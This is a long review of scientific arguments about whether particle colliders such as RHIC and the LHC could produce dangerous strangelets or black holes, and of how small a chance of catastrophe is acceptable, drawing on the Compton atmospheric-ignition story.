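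A single dangerous strangelet would convert the whole star, in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, so strangelets would destroy roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them a year. Astronomers observe no more than about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would have noticed if a new kind of explosion had raised that rate by half, or 0.0025 a year. It follows that p is below 10⁻¹⁹, which gives the ceiling of one in 50 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁸.

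If the conversion were slow, a star would shine more brightly than normal for a long time instead of exploding. Dar and colleagues compared this extra light with the observed brightness of galaxies and usually got the same limit. In their most pessimistic case, a strangelet takes about ten billion years to consume the Earth and a hundred times longer to consume a star. This makes the extra light a hundred times fainter and raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

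This argument doesn't depend on how often strangelets produced on the Moon are slow, but it does depend on the speed above which they are assumed to break up. The ceiling is inversely proportional to the cube of that speed. If strangelets broke up above a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the main ceiling would be a thousand times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

### Kent's loopholes

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and looked for ways both bounds could fail. He asked what properties a strangelet would need for the Moon and the stars to survive while the Earth did not, but he did not argue that the risk was high.

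The simplest objection to the lunar bound is that iron might be a poor substitute for gold. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, too few have happened on the Moon to provide a bound, whatever speeds one assumes. Jaffe and colleagues had called the speed distribution that defeats the lunar argument "bizarre", but Kent's objection doesn't depend on that distribution.

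Kent thought the break-up speed was the weakest point in the supernova argument. Another weak point is the long time before a star forms. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made at RHIC would have time to stop in solid matter and start growing, while one made in space would decay long before it became part of a star. A strangelet in space also meets mostly hydrogen, and fusing with hydrogen might turn it into something harmless even if fusing with heavier nuclei would not. Or the decays that follow each fusion might accelerate it enough that the next impact would break it apart.

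Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point about lifetimes in their revised review, though they estimated that strangelets which decay in this way would last at most about a ten-millionth of a second. They added that the lunar argument still applies to short-lived strangelets, because a strangelet made on the Moon is surrounded by rock from the start. To avoid both bounds, a critic must assume a suitable lifetime, or some other escape from the supernova argument, and also a separate reason why the Moon survived. The committee thought this highly contrived but conceded that no purely observational limit was completely satisfactory.

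Kent replied that scientists can normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being true, but not when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. A bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ is useful only to someone who is at least that confident in its assumptions. The same difficulty applies to safety arguments in general.

Kent also found a possible danger in positive strangelets, which the reviewers had dismissed. In the Sun, gravitational pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion between a strangelet and the surrounding nuclei, so even a positive one might start a runaway reaction. A strangelet might reach the Sun on a spacecraft. Kent pointed out that people send probes towards the Sun and that builders of space probes sometimes reuse parts from particle detectors. The supernova argument covers both positive and negative strangelets, but the argument from the Moon's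 survival covers only negative ones. The risk is easy to avoid by keeping old collider parts out of solar probes.

### Ice in a furnace

The supernova bound is much weaker for the LHC. Dar and colleagues calculated that the LHC's safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's, because its lead beams would have about thirty times the energy and cosmic rays of that energy are rare. With a similar number of collisions, the ceiling on the risk over ten years would be about one in a thousand. Treating iron as equivalent to lead would lower that ceiling by eleven orders of magnitude, but Kent questioned that assumption.

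Ellis and colleagues instead relied mainly on what RHIC had shown about how collisions make particles. In a hot gas, heavy particles are rarer than light ones by an amount that depends on the temperature, so the temperature can be worked out from the proportions of different particles. At RHIC the proportions matched a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. This was true even of the Omega, a rare particle made of three strange quarks. A strangelet would probably melt at some tens of billions of degrees, so Ellis and colleagues compared making one in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace.

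They expected collisions at the LHC to be at least as hot as those at RHIC, and to have a lower density of net nucleons (nucleons minus antinucleons), which a strangelet needs as raw material. The colliding nuclei supply the same number of net nucleons at any energy, but a more energetic collision spreads them over a larger volume. For both reasons, the LHC should be less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet. If this is right, the rarity of very energetic cosmic rays matters much less, because the more common, less energetic ones provide a stricter test.

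In the thermal model, each extra nucleon makes a nucleus about 300 times rarer at these temperatures. Ellis and colleagues estimated a chance of about 10⁻¹³ that the hot matter in the LHC's collisions would produce even one ordinary ten-nucleon nucleus in ten years, and they expected a strangelet of that size to be even rarer. Ordinary nuclei of this size can also break off the edges of the colliding nuclei, but that process doesn't make strangelets.

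A proposed mechanism called "distillation" could have got around this argument. In it, a hot plasma rich in nucleons cools slowly by giving off strange antiquarks, leaving a lump enriched in strange quarks. RHIC's plasma turned out to contain few net nucleons and to fly apart within 10⁻²³ seconds, too fast to cool this way.

Data from RHIC are also relevant to Kent's doubt about iron. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same thermal model described the results. The particles' speeds varied at least as widely as the committee had assumed for strangelets. Collisions of copper and of gold therefore behave alike for the particles physicists have measured, though a critic can still suppose that strangelets are an exception.

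### Searches and data from the LHC

Nobody has found a strangelet. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes a dedicated search at the AGS, led by Jack Sandweiss of the Brookhaven committee, that produced no candidates, and a similar search at CERN that also found no strangelets. Searches using chemists' methods have found none either. A stable strangelet in ordinary matter would look like an extremely heavy isotope, such as nitrogen with seven times its normal mass.

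Direct searches at colliders set weaker limits on strangelet production than the Moon does. Ellis and colleagues report that the STAR experiment at RHIC put the rate below one strangelet per million head-on gold collisions. If a tenth of RHIC's planned collisions were close to head-on, that limit would still allow about 20,000 strangelets over ten years.

Some critics think the searches for strangelets undermine the official safety case. Heavy Ion Alert, a group opposed to the LHC's lead collisions, points out that CERN researchers planned to look for strangelets with a detector called CASTOR, and that the theory behind the plan allowed for stable, negatively charged ones. The plan shows that some researchers at CERN took seriously a possibility that the safety review considered extremely remote. It isn't evidence that strangelets were likely, because physicists often look for things they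 don't expect to find.

The LHC's lead collisions tested the thermal model directly. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* reports that the first data confirmed the main ingredients of the 2008 estimate, and that a 2011 addendum set out this confirmation. Later results from ALICE, the LHC's main heavy-ion experiment, also support the model. *Multi-strange baryon production in p–Pb collisions* (ALICE Collaboration, 2016) notes that thermal models fit the abundances of particles with several strange quarks in heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, at RHIC and at lower energies. *Event-by-event production of multistrange hadrons* (ALICE Collaboration, 2024) finds that a model of this type also describes how the production of such particles varies between collisions, but a rival type does not.

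These particles contain at most three strange quarks, and a strangelet of size ten would contain about ten, so the safety estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about ten trillion before the LHC's hot matter was likely to make even one ordinary nucleus of that size.

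## Black holes and the three-layer argument

The official reason for not fearing black holes from colliders changed twice between 1999 and 2008. In 1999, during the alarm over RHIC, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN's reviewers responded in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once. By 2008, CERN's reviewers were arguing that even a black hole that never evaporated would be harmless.

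The 2008 argument has three layers. A microscopic black hole should decay. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would already have stopped many like it. If it neither decayed nor kept its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or others like it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

### Two readings of the history

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) thinks these changes could be a sign that the physicists had settled on the conclusion first and looked for arguments afterwards. By Johnson's account, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation cast doubt on the theory in 2004, and CERN then stopped relying on it and commissioned a new analysis. Johnson also quotes John Ellis, who co-wrote the LSAG report and said in 2010 that the safety reviews had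 no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Ellis said this was because the cosmic-ray argument answers every new speculation, but that people still had a right to see CERN demonstrate it. Johnson accepts that none of this makes the LHC dangerous.

The physicists saw the new arguments as additions to the evaporation argument. Ellis and colleagues still put evaporation first in 2008. CERN had stopped relying on that argument alone but had not dropped it, contrary to what Johnson's account suggests. Giddings and Mangano, who did the detailed calculations behind the report, called the case for decay very strong and presented their paper as an independent check on what would happen if black holes did not decay.

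The dates fit both readings. Only the 1999 assurance failed. It was correct under general relativity, but it assumed that gravity works the same way at very short distances. Within two years, two papers, one of them co-written by Steven Giddings, showed how that assumption could be wrong. The argument from evaporation has not failed, because nobody has shown that a black hole from a collider would last. Adding arguments after reaching a conclusion isn't a fault if the arguments are good, so the better test is how well each one holds up without the others.

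### How extra dimensions would make black holes possible

In ordinary space, halving the distance between two objects makes their gravitational attraction four times as strong. If space has extra dimensions curled up too small to notice, gravity grows faster than this at distances smaller than the curled-up dimensions. With D dimensions, including time, the force at these distances is proportional to 1/r^(D−2), where r is the distance between the objects. In six dimensions, halving the distance therefore makes gravity sixteen times as strong.

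Gravity could then become strong at about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, which corresponds to an energy of around 1 TeV. Physicists call the energy at which gravity becomes strong the Planck energy. Without extra dimensions, it is more than 10¹⁵ TeV, far out of reach.

The more extra dimensions there are, the smaller they have to be to produce this effect. For a Planck energy of 1 TeV, Giddings and Mangano calculated a radius of about half a millimetre if there are six dimensions in all, 36 ångströms if there are seven, and less than a tenth of an ångström if there are eight or more. An ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the radius of an atom. The crossover scale, the distance at which gravity changes from the steep law to the ordinary one, largely determines how fast a black hole could grow. In these theories it is typically five or six times the radius of the extra dimensions.

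### Why a black hole should decay

Hawking radiation arises near a black hole's horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. According to quantum mechanics, particle-antiparticle pairs appear there. One member of a pair can fall in while the other escapes and carries energy away, so the black hole loses mass. The radiation's temperature is inversely proportional to the black hole's radius, so a tiny black hole is extremely hot. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, during which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

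Stephen Hawking's original calculation that black holes radiate uses waves of such high frequency that the theory behind it shouldn't apply to them. The physicist William Unruh called the derivation "nonsense" for this reason, and with Ralf Schützhold built a speculative model in which black holes might not radiate. But Unruh thought the effect was "almost certainly right". Giddings and Mangano point out that physicists have since reached Hawking's result by several other routes, some of which avoid such high frequencies.

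A more general argument for decay, which doesn't depend on horizons, is that in quantum mechanics a particle decays unless a conservation law forbids it. An electron is stable because electric charge cannot disappear and no lighter particle can carry it away. A black hole made from two quarks has no property that ordinary particles lack, so no conservation law forbids its decay, and it can decay into the same particles that can form it. Because formation and decay are linked, a black hole that forms easily cannot decay only slowly.

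Ellis and colleagues also considered black holes made in pairs, carrying equal and opposite amounts of some unknown conserved property. The lightest such black hole could be stable, but it could not grow because it would immediately radiate away any ordinary matter it absorbed.

These are good reasons to expect decay, and the general argument would hold even if Hawking's calculation were wrong. But both are theoretical predictions about conditions for which nobody has a complete theory of gravity, so a cautious reviewer would want to know what happens if they are wrong.

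### Why a stable one should keep its charge

Most black holes would start out charged, and the Earth or the Sun would stop any charged ones that cosmic rays made. Ellis and colleagues estimated that if these black holes were stable, billions would have accumulated by now. Since the Earth and the Sun are still here, stable charged black holes are either impossible to make at these energies or harmless.

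This argument fails only if the black hole loses its charge. It would normally do so through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the intense electric field around the black hole creates pairs of charged particles from empty space. The particle with the opposite charge falls in and cancels the black hole's charge. This process closely resembles Hawking radiation, and a theory that rules out one would probably rule out the other. Even a neutral black hole might become positively charged, because it would absorb protons more readily than the much lighter electrons.

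The argument from charge is therefore most useful when the argument from decay fails. If quantum mechanics near a black hole is so different from what physicists expect that the black hole doesn't evaporate, it probably doesn't discharge either, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is again good evidence of safety.

Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that black holes might lose their charge but never evaporate if physicists have misunderstood something about horizons in particular. Hawking radiation depends on the horizon itself, whereas the Schwinger mechanism, which removes the charge, works in the electric field outside it. Giddings and Mangano could describe such a case only by imposing conditions at the horizon that they called "rather artificial". But they could not strictly rule it out, so they assumed it was true and worked out the consequences.

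### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

The calculation assumes that extra dimensions exist, that the LHC makes stable, neutral black holes, and that a few of them are slow enough for Earth's gravity to hold. Such a black hole absorbs any matter that comes within its capture radius, r, so its mass grows at a rate of πr²ρv, where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter and v is the black hole's speed through it.

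At first the capture radius is smaller than an atom. Electric forces hold each nucleus in place, and the black hole can absorb a nucleus only by passing close enough for its gravity to overcome those forces. Once the capture radius is larger than an atom, matter flows in from all sides at a rate that depends on the density of the material and the speed of sound in it. In both phases the capture radius is much larger than the black hole, so Giddings and Mangano could use well-tested physics without knowing what happens inside the black hole.

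The black hole grows quickly while its capture radius is smaller than the crossover scale, because gravity is strong at those distances. At larger distances it pulls only as hard as any other object of the same mass, and a few tonnes attract very little, so growth slows. With eight or more dimensions, this slowdown comes before the capture radius reaches the size of an atom. The capture radius then takes around 100 billion years to reach that size. By then the black hole would weigh about 100,000 tonnes, as much as a large ship, and its growth could release at most about 300 kilowatts.

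With six dimensions, the crossover scale is far larger than an atom, and the black hole could consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years. Five dimensions would be as dangerous. A fifth dimension that was simply curled up would have to be so large that astronomers would already have noticed it, but a strongly curved one could be small enough to escape detection.

| Total dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
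|---|---|---|
| 5, strongly curved | 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | about 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun has about five billion years left. For eight or more dimensions, the black hole's slow growth is reassuring by itself. For seven, the shortest estimated growth time is only slightly longer than the Sun's remaining life, and for five and six the calculation gives no reassurance. "These times are too short to provide comfortable constraints," Giddings and Mangano wrote, so they looked for constraints from stars.

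### Old white dwarfs

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star. It has about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and a cubic centimetre from its centre can weigh ten tonnes. If the LHC can make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays must have made them on white dwarfs too. Giddings and Mangano had to show that this would happen often enough, that the star would stop the black holes, and that the black holes would then consume it quickly.

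Even on pessimistic assumptions, a white dwarf would trap enough black holes for the argument to work. If every high-energy cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, black holes would be much rarer, but a white dwarf would still trap more than 5,000 in 10 million years. On the most pessimistic estimate of how much collision energy goes into the black hole, the white dwarf would trap more than 100 in 50 million years.

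Stopping a neutral black hole is harder, because it slows down only by swallowing matter and by deflecting particles with its gravity. With six dimensions, the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would have to pass through up to 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre to stop. A white dwarf with the mass of the Sun has twice that along its diameter. With seven dimensions, the heaviest black holes would have to pass through three times as much, which only a white dwarf at least 1.1 times as massive as the Sun can provide. This narrow margin matters less because, with seven dimensions, any black hole heavier than 6 TeV would take more than 20 billion years to consume the Earth, and a white dwarf of the Sun's mass easily stops the lighter ones.

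Many white dwarfs are unsuitable because their strong magnetic fields make cosmic rays radiate away their energy before reaching the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight with about the Sun's mass or more and fields weak enough to let the rays through. These are from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years old, and each is old enough to contradict the times in the table.

With eight or more dimensions, even heavy white dwarfs might not stop the heaviest black holes. Neutron stars would, because they are more than ten million times denser than white dwarfs, but their magnetic fields keep out most of the relevant cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes on the companion, which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This evidence depends on how many of the cosmic rays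 are protons, but the argument that the Earth is safe doesn't rely on it, because black holes grow so slowly in those theories.

### Why the two ranges leave no gap

The table covers only a few simple theories. Extra dimensions can also be curved in ways that change the crossover scale, so Giddings and Mangano restated the argument for any crossover scale.

If the crossover scale is below about 200 ångströms, gravity weakens early and the Earth would outlast the Sun, because the two slowest phases of the black hole's growth would each take at least three billion years. If the crossover scale is above about 15 ångströms, a black hole would consume a white dwarf within about five million years, so the survival of old white dwarfs shows that no such black holes exist. Every possible value falls into at least one of these ranges, and values between 15 and 200 ångströms fall into both. At 100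 ångströms, the same formulas imply that the Earth would last at least 12 billion years and a white dwarf less than one million. Either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten and the ranges would still cover every value, provided the other limit was right.

One should assume that black holes grow as fast as possible when showing that the Earth is safe, but as slowly as possible when showing that they would have destroyed a white dwarf. If one assumed faster growth in the white dwarf, one might take its survival as evidence of safety when it actually had a slowly growing black hole inside it.

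Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that would make a black hole grow faster in the Earth and slower in a white dwarf. Nobody knows exactly how a black hole grows while gravity is changing from the steep law to the ordinary one. For this phase, they used the largest possible capture radius and the faster growth law for the Earth, and the smallest radius and the slower law for white dwarfs. They also treated the Earth as a liquid that flows freely into the black hole, although solid rock would resist.

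The ratio between the times a black hole would take to consume the Earth and a white dwarf is more robust than either time by itself. At the same crossover scale, the Earth would take about 19,000 times as long to consume, mostly because the white dwarf is so dense. If the calculation makes black holes grow far too quickly in both, the white dwarf argument gets weaker, but the Earth gets safer by the same factor. A white dwarf that has survived for a billion years still implies that the Earth would last for about 19 trillion. A mistake is dangerous only if it affects the Earth and the star differently. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist in Bonn, found a scenario in which a mistake would affect them differently.

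### Plaga's objection

In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Plaga accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but objected to their assumptions. They had considered black holes that evaporate at once and ones that never evaporate. Plaga considered one that evaporates slowly at first and radiates more strongly as it grows.

The idea came from a model that the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002. Hawking's calculation treats a black hole as a hot object whose temperature doesn't change when it emits a particle. For a very small black hole this can't be quite right, since one particle may carry off much of its energy. Casadio and Harms kept the total energy fixed instead, and found that light black holes radiate much less than Hawking's formula implies. In their model, the radiated power rises in proportion to the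 mass up to a certain threshold.

In Plaga's example, a black hole from the LHC would last about two seconds if left alone. Inside the Earth, it would grow to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then it would be emitting 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun, and the pressure of this radiation would hold back the surrounding matter. At this balance, called the Eddington limit, the black hole would stop growing. It would turn about half a kilogram of rock into radiation every second, releasing as much energy as a 12-megaton bomb. Plaga expected global heating and earthquakes, or, if the black hole stayed near the surface, something like a continuous nuclear explosion at CERN.

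The same black hole would have little effect on a white dwarf. At the star's centre it would give off about a thousand times as much power as in the Earth, but this is only about a ten-thousandth of the heat the star already loses. Old white dwarfs could therefore contain such black holes, and the survival of these stars would not show that the Earth was safe.

Plaga's second objection was that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes with at least three times the Planck energy. They chose this cut-off because nobody can reliably predict how lighter ones behave. Lighter black holes might interact more weakly with matter and pass straight through a white dwarf. In some cases, Plaga noted, an interaction less than ten times weaker than expected would be enough. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), summarizes the complaint that the cut-off may be sensible for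 analysing data from a detector but not for assessing the risk of a disaster.

### The replies

Giddings and Mangano answered Plaga before the LHC started, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They calculated that a black hole the size of the one in Plaga's example, with a radius of 10⁻⁷ metres, would radiate about a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga's figure was 10²³ times higher. They traced the discrepancy to a formula relating mass to power that holds only for ordinary four-dimensional black holes. A four-dimensional black hole of one kilogram would be about 10²⁰ times smaller than Plaga's and therefore far hotter. They also pointed out that the scenario was supposed to involve unusually weak radiation but ended with radiation far stronger than Hawking's formula allows for a black hole of that size.

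Plaga replied in a revised version that the formula came directly from Casadio and Harms, and that using Hawking's formula to test an alternative to Hawking's theory assumes that Hawking's theory is right. This is logically fair, but it doesn't explain why such a large, cool object should shine so brightly. Giddings and Mangano considered such a great departure from the standard theory implausible for a black hole that had already grown large.

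The model's inventors also disagreed with Plaga. Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009) argued against runaway growth in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*. As Plaga describes their result, the black hole decays before its capture radius reaches the size of an atom if the model's threshold mass is below about 10,000 kilograms. They considered higher values physically unreasonable. Plaga answered that one of their formulas gives a dangerous threshold mass if the extra dimension is curved on a scale of more than about 15 micrometres, and that experiments at the time had ruled out only scales above 44 micrometres. Another formula they considered possible gives a dangerous threshold mass for any reasonable scale.

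Plaga's scenario also depends on the black hole losing its charge almost immediately. If it stayed charged, the Earth would have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, at least those lighter than about 7 TeV, and the resulting heat would have been noticed because it would be more than a thousand times that from the planet's interior. The scenario therefore requires extra dimensions, a disputed model of evaporation with a favourable threshold, and rapid loss of charge. This makes it very unlikely, but it shows that a process can be catastrophic for the Earth and have little effect on a white dwarf, a possibility that the comparison between the two bodies had not allowed for.

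Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address the objection about light black holes. This leaves a gap, but only in the evidence from stars. That evidence is needed only if light black holes are stable and neutral.

Plaga proposed three precautions for the first years of running:

1. Raise the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time, and look for signs of danger before going further.
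2. Avoid running the machine while analysing only a tiny fraction of the collisions. CERN planned to record about one in ten million.
3. Watch for long-lived black holes as the data come in, and stop the beams if one appears.

Raising the energy gradually would help only if someone also watched for black holes. CERN did start at half the design energy, about three and a half times the previous record, but it did so because of the magnet fault.

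### Searches at the LHC

Physicists at the LHC have looked for black holes since the machine started, mainly because finding one would be evidence of extra dimensions. A black hole that evaporated inside a detector would release a burst of many energetic particles of different kinds. *Search for black holes and sphalerons using novel machine learning techniques* (Vami and Zhang, 2025) describes how the CMS team looked for such bursts in proton collisions from 2016 to 2018. The team measured how much two collisions differ in the pattern of particles they produce, which helps separate an unusual burst from ordinary debris.

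Plaga cited a prediction that the LHC might make up to one black hole a second. CMS has found none. Its latest results, in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026), rule out black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model and the number of extra dimensions. The collisions had a total energy of 13 TeV, so the search covers most of the range the machine could reach. The limits are 1 to 1.6 TeV higher than those from the previous CMS search.

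These results are less relevant to safety than they appear, because CMS searched for black holes that decay. A stable, neutral black hole would leave the detector without producing a burst of particles. The absence of bursts is evidence against the theories in which the LHC makes black holes, but someone who doubts that black holes evaporate can object that CMS looked for the wrong signal.

Tests of the extra dimensions themselves don't have this problem. If gravity is strong at LHC energies, some collisions should emit gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, which would escape undetected and leave the visible particles with unbalanced momentum. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, report that searches for this effect had put the Planck energy above 3.5 TeV. They expect the lightest black hole that current theory can describe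 to have five times the Planck energy, at least if there are six dimensions. At that limit, it would have 17.5 TeV, more than the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. On Giddings and Mangano's more cautious assumption of three times the Planck energy, it would have 10.5 TeV, which is within the LHC's reach.

### A collider seven times as powerful

Sokolov and Pshirkov asked whether the argument would also cover a 100 TeV machine, such as CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider. They repeated Giddings and Mangano's analysis for stable black holes and concentrated on theories with six dimensions. With seven or more, a black hole would again take longer than the life of the Solar System to consume the Earth. With five, a black hole would be dangerous only if the curvature were finely tuned.

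Their calculations also revealed a small error in the earlier work. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that all black holes from a collider would have the lowest possible mass, so they underestimated how many would be slow enough to stay in the Earth. For the 100 TeV machine, this assumption would miss between about a third and a half of the trapped black holes. The error didn't affect the conclusion about the LHC, because that argument already assumed that the Earth would trap some.

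The evidence from white dwarfs still holds for charged black holes. If all the relevant cosmic rays were protons, a white dwarf would have stopped at least 66,000 of these black holes over a billion years, for any Planck energy low enough for the new collider to make them. Even if only a few in every 100,000 of those cosmic rays were protons, it would have stopped at least one.

The evidence is incomplete for neutral black holes. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that a heavy white dwarf would have trapped at least one in a billion years only if the Planck energy is below 7.3 TeV. The collider could make black holes at Planck energies up to nearly 14 TeV. Between these two values is what they call a "loophole", where the collider could produce stable, neutral black holes that white dwarfs would not have trapped. When the Planck energy is higher, gravity is weaker at short distances, so the black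 holes are harder to stop. Cosmic rays energetic enough to make them are also rarer. Better measurements of what cosmic rays consist of would barely raise the white dwarf limit, which would reach only 7.4 TeV even if they were all protons.

Neutron stars can stop almost any black hole, but the evidence available in 2016 gave a weaker limit for them, of about 4 to 5.4 TeV, because too few black holes would reach them. Very energetic neutrinos could change this, because they have no charge and so can pass through a neutron star's magnetic field and make black holes when they hit the surface. Sokolov and Pshirkov needed a measured flux of neutrinos above 100,000 TeV, but the most energetic neutrino anyone had detected by then had less than a tenth of that energy. Old neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy would also help, because cosmic rays striking the dense gas there should make more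 black holes than elsewhere. Until astronomers have such evidence, the safety case for a 100 TeV collider depends, for neutral black holes in this range, on the theory that black holes should decay and that any that didn't should not be neutral.

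## How small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable

Evidence from cosmic rays, the Moon and old stars puts upper bounds on the risk from a collider, but deciding whether to run it also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. That depends on what the experiment is worth and how bad a catastrophe would be. People who agree about all the physics can still disagree about both, and the limits they have proposed range from a few in a million to one in 10²² a year.

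### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that going ahead safely is worth B, that a catastrophe costs L, and that cancelling the project brings neither. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only when

p < B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile. When L is far larger than B, as it is for any threat to the whole Earth, the threshold is almost exactly B/L.

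*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts the lives at stake at the LHC at 6.5 billion. If the knowledge from the collider is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 1,000 divided by 6,500,001,000, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is one chance in 6.5 million for the whole programme. The paper reaches the same figure by limiting expected deaths to 1,000, a number chosen purely for illustration. The two calculations agree because a benefit worth 1,000 lives is just enough to offset 1,000 expected deaths.

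The threshold is inversely proportional to L. The table shows the threshold for three sizes of benefit, first counting only people now alive and then using Kent's rough figure for everyone who might live in the future.

| Lives counted in L | Benefit worth 10 lives | Benefit worth 1,000 lives | Benefit worth 1 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
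| 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |

If L has no upper limit, the threshold goes to zero and no fixed benefit can justify any risk. But someone who counts future people in L has to count them in B as well. If a project would lower the chance of human extinction from some other cause by an amount q, that benefit is worth q × L, and the threshold becomes q/(1 + q), which is close to q however large L is. A project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million could therefore justify a risk of almost one in a million. Such a case is hard to make for a particle collider but easier for a technology whose supporters expect it to prevent other disasters, which matters for the thresholds that people have proposed for AI.

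### Compton's three in a million

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project had faced a similar decision during the Second World War. In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Emil Konopinski and others at Los Alamos later did a more thorough analysis and reached the same conclusion.

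In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a newspaper magazine. By Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also give the figure as three in a million. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

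No known calculation produced either number. Kent found no numerical probability in the Los Alamos analysis, which gave physical reasons why the reaction would die out, left open a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had instead said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless.

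Bethe became more dismissive of the danger over the years. Bethe (1946) called public concern about igniting the air or the sea "very well taken" and worth examining in detail. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". He said it had not crossed his mind as he watched the test in July 1945, and that Compton had never seen the calculations.

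The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it is more interesting as a limit, because Compton apparently named a probability at which he would have given up a weapon his country badly wanted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was causing on an average day. If Compton had counted only the living and thought the bomb would shorten the war by even a few days, the formula would have allowed a much higher risk. His limit makes more sense if he thought the end of humanity was far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Buck quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance.

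B can also shrink while a project is under way. The Americans started the atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. Any limit on acceptable risk that was based on that fear therefore needed revising.

### What the RHIC papers called safe

Nobody stated an acceptable level of risk before RHIC started, but Dar and colleagues called their upper bound of one in 50 million "safe and stringent" and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the true risk were as high as their bound, which works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, 500 million years of collisions would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The result shows that the Earth would probably survive the early part of such a run, as Kent pointed out, but it leaves open the possibility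 that the Earth would probably be destroyed by the end.

Jaffe and colleagues made the same mistake in the first version of their review. They described the result of Dar and colleagues as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the rate at which RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. By this standard, a collider with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the planet would count as safe.

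Their own bounds from the Moon allowed more expected deaths. The weakest one they had called comfortable, 10⁻⁴, allows 600,000, and the revised figure of 10⁻⁵ allows 60,000, compared with 120 for the bound from exploding stars. In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how good physicists could have found such numbers reassuring. The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster at RHIC, but almost no evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance of one. If disaster had been almost certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the chance of disaster was one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one dangerous strangelet there on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

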